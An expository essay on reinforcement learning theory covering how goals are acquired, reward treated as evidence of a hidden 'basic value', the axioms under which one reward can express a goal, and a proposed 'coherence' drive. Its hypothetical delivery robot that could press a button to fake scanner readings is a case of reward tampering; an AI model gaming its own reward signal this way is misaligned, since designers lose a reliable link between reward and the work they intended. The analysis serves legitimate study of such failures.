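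Molinaro and Collins (2025) write in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* that this flexibility takes mental effort and makes learning less efficient. They propose that with consistent practice people form a simpler rule for what counts as success and store it in long-term memory. People also become attached to the goals they choose. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this often helps, because a stable goal saves mental effort and keeps people going when no reward is in sight.

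None of this explains how someone acquires a goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest several sources, including bodily needs, past successes and other people's goals. For example, a child might want to become a doctor because a parent is one. They admit that their account is circular, because goals determine what is rewarding and past rewards determine which goals seem worth choosing. They think this circularity exists in real minds and may help explain addiction. A drug makes drug-related goals seem more valuable, so the person chooses them again.

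### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026) treats the circle as a serious objection in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning. Acquiring a new goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a standard of better and worse. If existing goals provide that standard, we still have to explain how the agent acquired those goals, and so on without end.

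Innate signals for things like food, sex and injury could stop the regress. But then love and science would only be ways to produce such signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly.

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both updates the agent's value estimates and defines what the agent is trying to maximise. De Font-Reaulx separates these roles by proposing an agent that tries to maximise a hidden quantity called *basic value*. The reward signal is only evidence about basic value, much as the image on the retina is evidence about an object's distance.

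Suppose a delivery has a basic value of 1 and the scanner at the customer's door reads 0.8 or 1.2 at random. The readings average 1, so the robot learns the right value. Now suppose the robot can press a button that makes the scanner read 1. If the robot knows what the button does, it learns nothing about deliveries from that reading, so it has no reason to press the button. A knowledge-seeking agent also gains nothing from fake observations, but this robot can care about parcels instead of knowledge.

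Reasoning can also change the agent's values without any new reward. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less.

He states that the ordinary learning rule still finds the right values if the signal is *unbiased*, meaning that its average in each situation equals the basic value of that step. The result also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state. Learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of −0.2 and a signal of 1, while an apple has a basic value of 0.5 and a signal of 0.4, each meal makes the agent more confident that doughnuts are better. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule also needs evidence that isn't systematically misleading in order to converge.

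The robot therefore avoids the button only if it already believes that deliveries matter and readings don't. Suppose instead that it is unsure which of the two matters. Every delivery puts a parcel in a customer's hands and produces a reading of 1, so deliveries support both possibilities equally. Pressing the button produces a reading without a parcel, but the robot can't tell from the reading whether it has gained anything of value. Its choice depends on the beliefs its designer gave it at the start.

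De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value correct. He defines basic value by its role in the mind and points out that someone could devote a life to holiness even if nothing were holy. But a signal is misleading only if there is a correct answer it can differ from. For a robot, that answer could be whatever its designer intended, but it is less clear what it would be for a person.

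On this view, the usual distinction between terminal and instrumental goals no longer applies. The robot delivers parcels and explores streets because it expects both to have basic value.

### Which goals can one number express?

The reward hypothesis holds that a single reward can express any goal. To find out when this is true, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including lotteries that produce one history or another. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

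- **Completeness:** for any two options, the goal ranks one higher or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
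- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each whole history has a numerical utility u. The fifth allows the agent to build up that utility one step at a time:

u(step followed by h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

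Some apparently reasonable goals break these axioms. Completeness fails if some values can't be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of happiness and justice. It may be that neither is better than the other, yet they aren't equally good.

A traffic rule can break the fifth axiom. Suppose the robot passes two junctions a day, and its owner wants it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first junction and c and d at the second. The acceptable days earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. The two acceptable days have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable days earn more than both unacceptable ones.

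A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose the owner wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one noise complaint a day on average. The quiet route brings one delivery and one complaint a day, and the fast route brings three deliveries and two complaints, so only the quiet route meets the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot at the depot on half the days. The quiet route then averages half a delivery a day. The fast route averages one and a half deliveries and one complaint, so it now meets the limit and makes more deliveries. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can break both independence and continuity.

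Continuity also fails for the rule that deliveries always come first and novelty only breaks ties, which is the ideal behind Chen and colleagues' constraint on curiosity. Under this rule, a new street is better than nothing, but any chance of a delivery, however small, is better than the new street. No lottery between a delivery and nothing is therefore exactly as good as the street. No exploration weight β can express this rule for every possible choice, but in a task with a limited number of policies, a small enough β can still lead to the right policy.

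Bowling and colleagues reply to several of these objections. People can pursue a consistent goal even though, as psychologists have shown, their choices often break the axioms. Adding information to the agent's state also lets a single reward express some goals it otherwise couldn't. If the robot's state includes its first turn of the day, the reward at the second junction can depend on that turn. The same change works for some goals that involve avoiding risk.

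Their framework also excludes preferences about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. If two robots always produce the same histories, the framework ranks them equally. A designer might prefer one, since the two could behave differently in a new town, as with the robot that heads for porch lights.

The theorem shows when a suitable reward exists, but not whether an agent that learns from that reward will do well. For example, the bird rewarded for eating worms ate about one in its life, even though that reward perfectly expressed the designer's goal.

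*Three Dogmas* is milder about the reward hypothesis than its title suggests. It asks researchers to recognise the limits of a single reward and to consider other ways of describing goals. It objects more strongly to the field's habits of studying environments more than agents and of treating learning as something that ends once the agent finds a solution. But an agent can keep adapting all its life while maximising one reward, so these objections aren't arguments against using a single reward.

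### Coherence as a second principle

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) makes a more radical proposal. It argues that reward is not quite enough, although Precup also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. Most of the theory relies on the *Markov assumption*, that the agent's current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. The bird's state didn't meet this assumption because it left out which corridors the bird had checked.

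When the assumption fails, an agent has to construct a more useful state, and it can do this partly by changing its surroundings. People tidy a desk before starting work. Expert Tetris players rotate falling pieces, though they could save moves by rotating them in their heads. In a well-known philosophical example, a man with Alzheimer's disease keeps an address in a notebook that serves as his memory.

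Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that actions such as taking notes can, and should, lead to more reward, but they deny that reward drives these actions. The benefit comes later, and an agent that assumes its state is complete will treat the effect of its notes as noise, so it may learn to take notes only by luck. They therefore propose a second drive, *coherence*, towards a good fit between the agent and its surroundings.

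To express this mathematically, they change how the agent estimates value. Normally, it multiplies each feature of its situation by a weight. They turn both into complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. For a feature φ and a weight w whose angles differ by d, the product is

|w||φ|(cos d + i sin d)

The real part is value in the usual sense, and the imaginary part represents confusion the agent hasn't resolved. If the sizes are 1 and 2 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 1 and the imaginary part is about 1.73. When the angles match, the real part rises to 2 and the imaginary part falls to 0. The agent has doubled its value by making better sense of its surroundings, without receiving more reward.

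Harutyunyan and colleagues leave algorithms to later work and report no experiments. They think coherence makes successful reward-seeking possible, so they don't want it to be another bonus that the agent trades against reward. But if the robot can raise its estimated value by reorganising the depot, it may do that when it should be delivering parcels, and the paper gives no rule to prevent this.

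Even with the best reward function researchers found in a long search, the bird caught far fewer worms than a bird with a memory could. As a test, researchers could give it pebbles to drop in corridors it has already checked. If a drive for coherence led it to use the pebbles as markers sooner than a reward for worms alone did, that would be evidence for a second principle.
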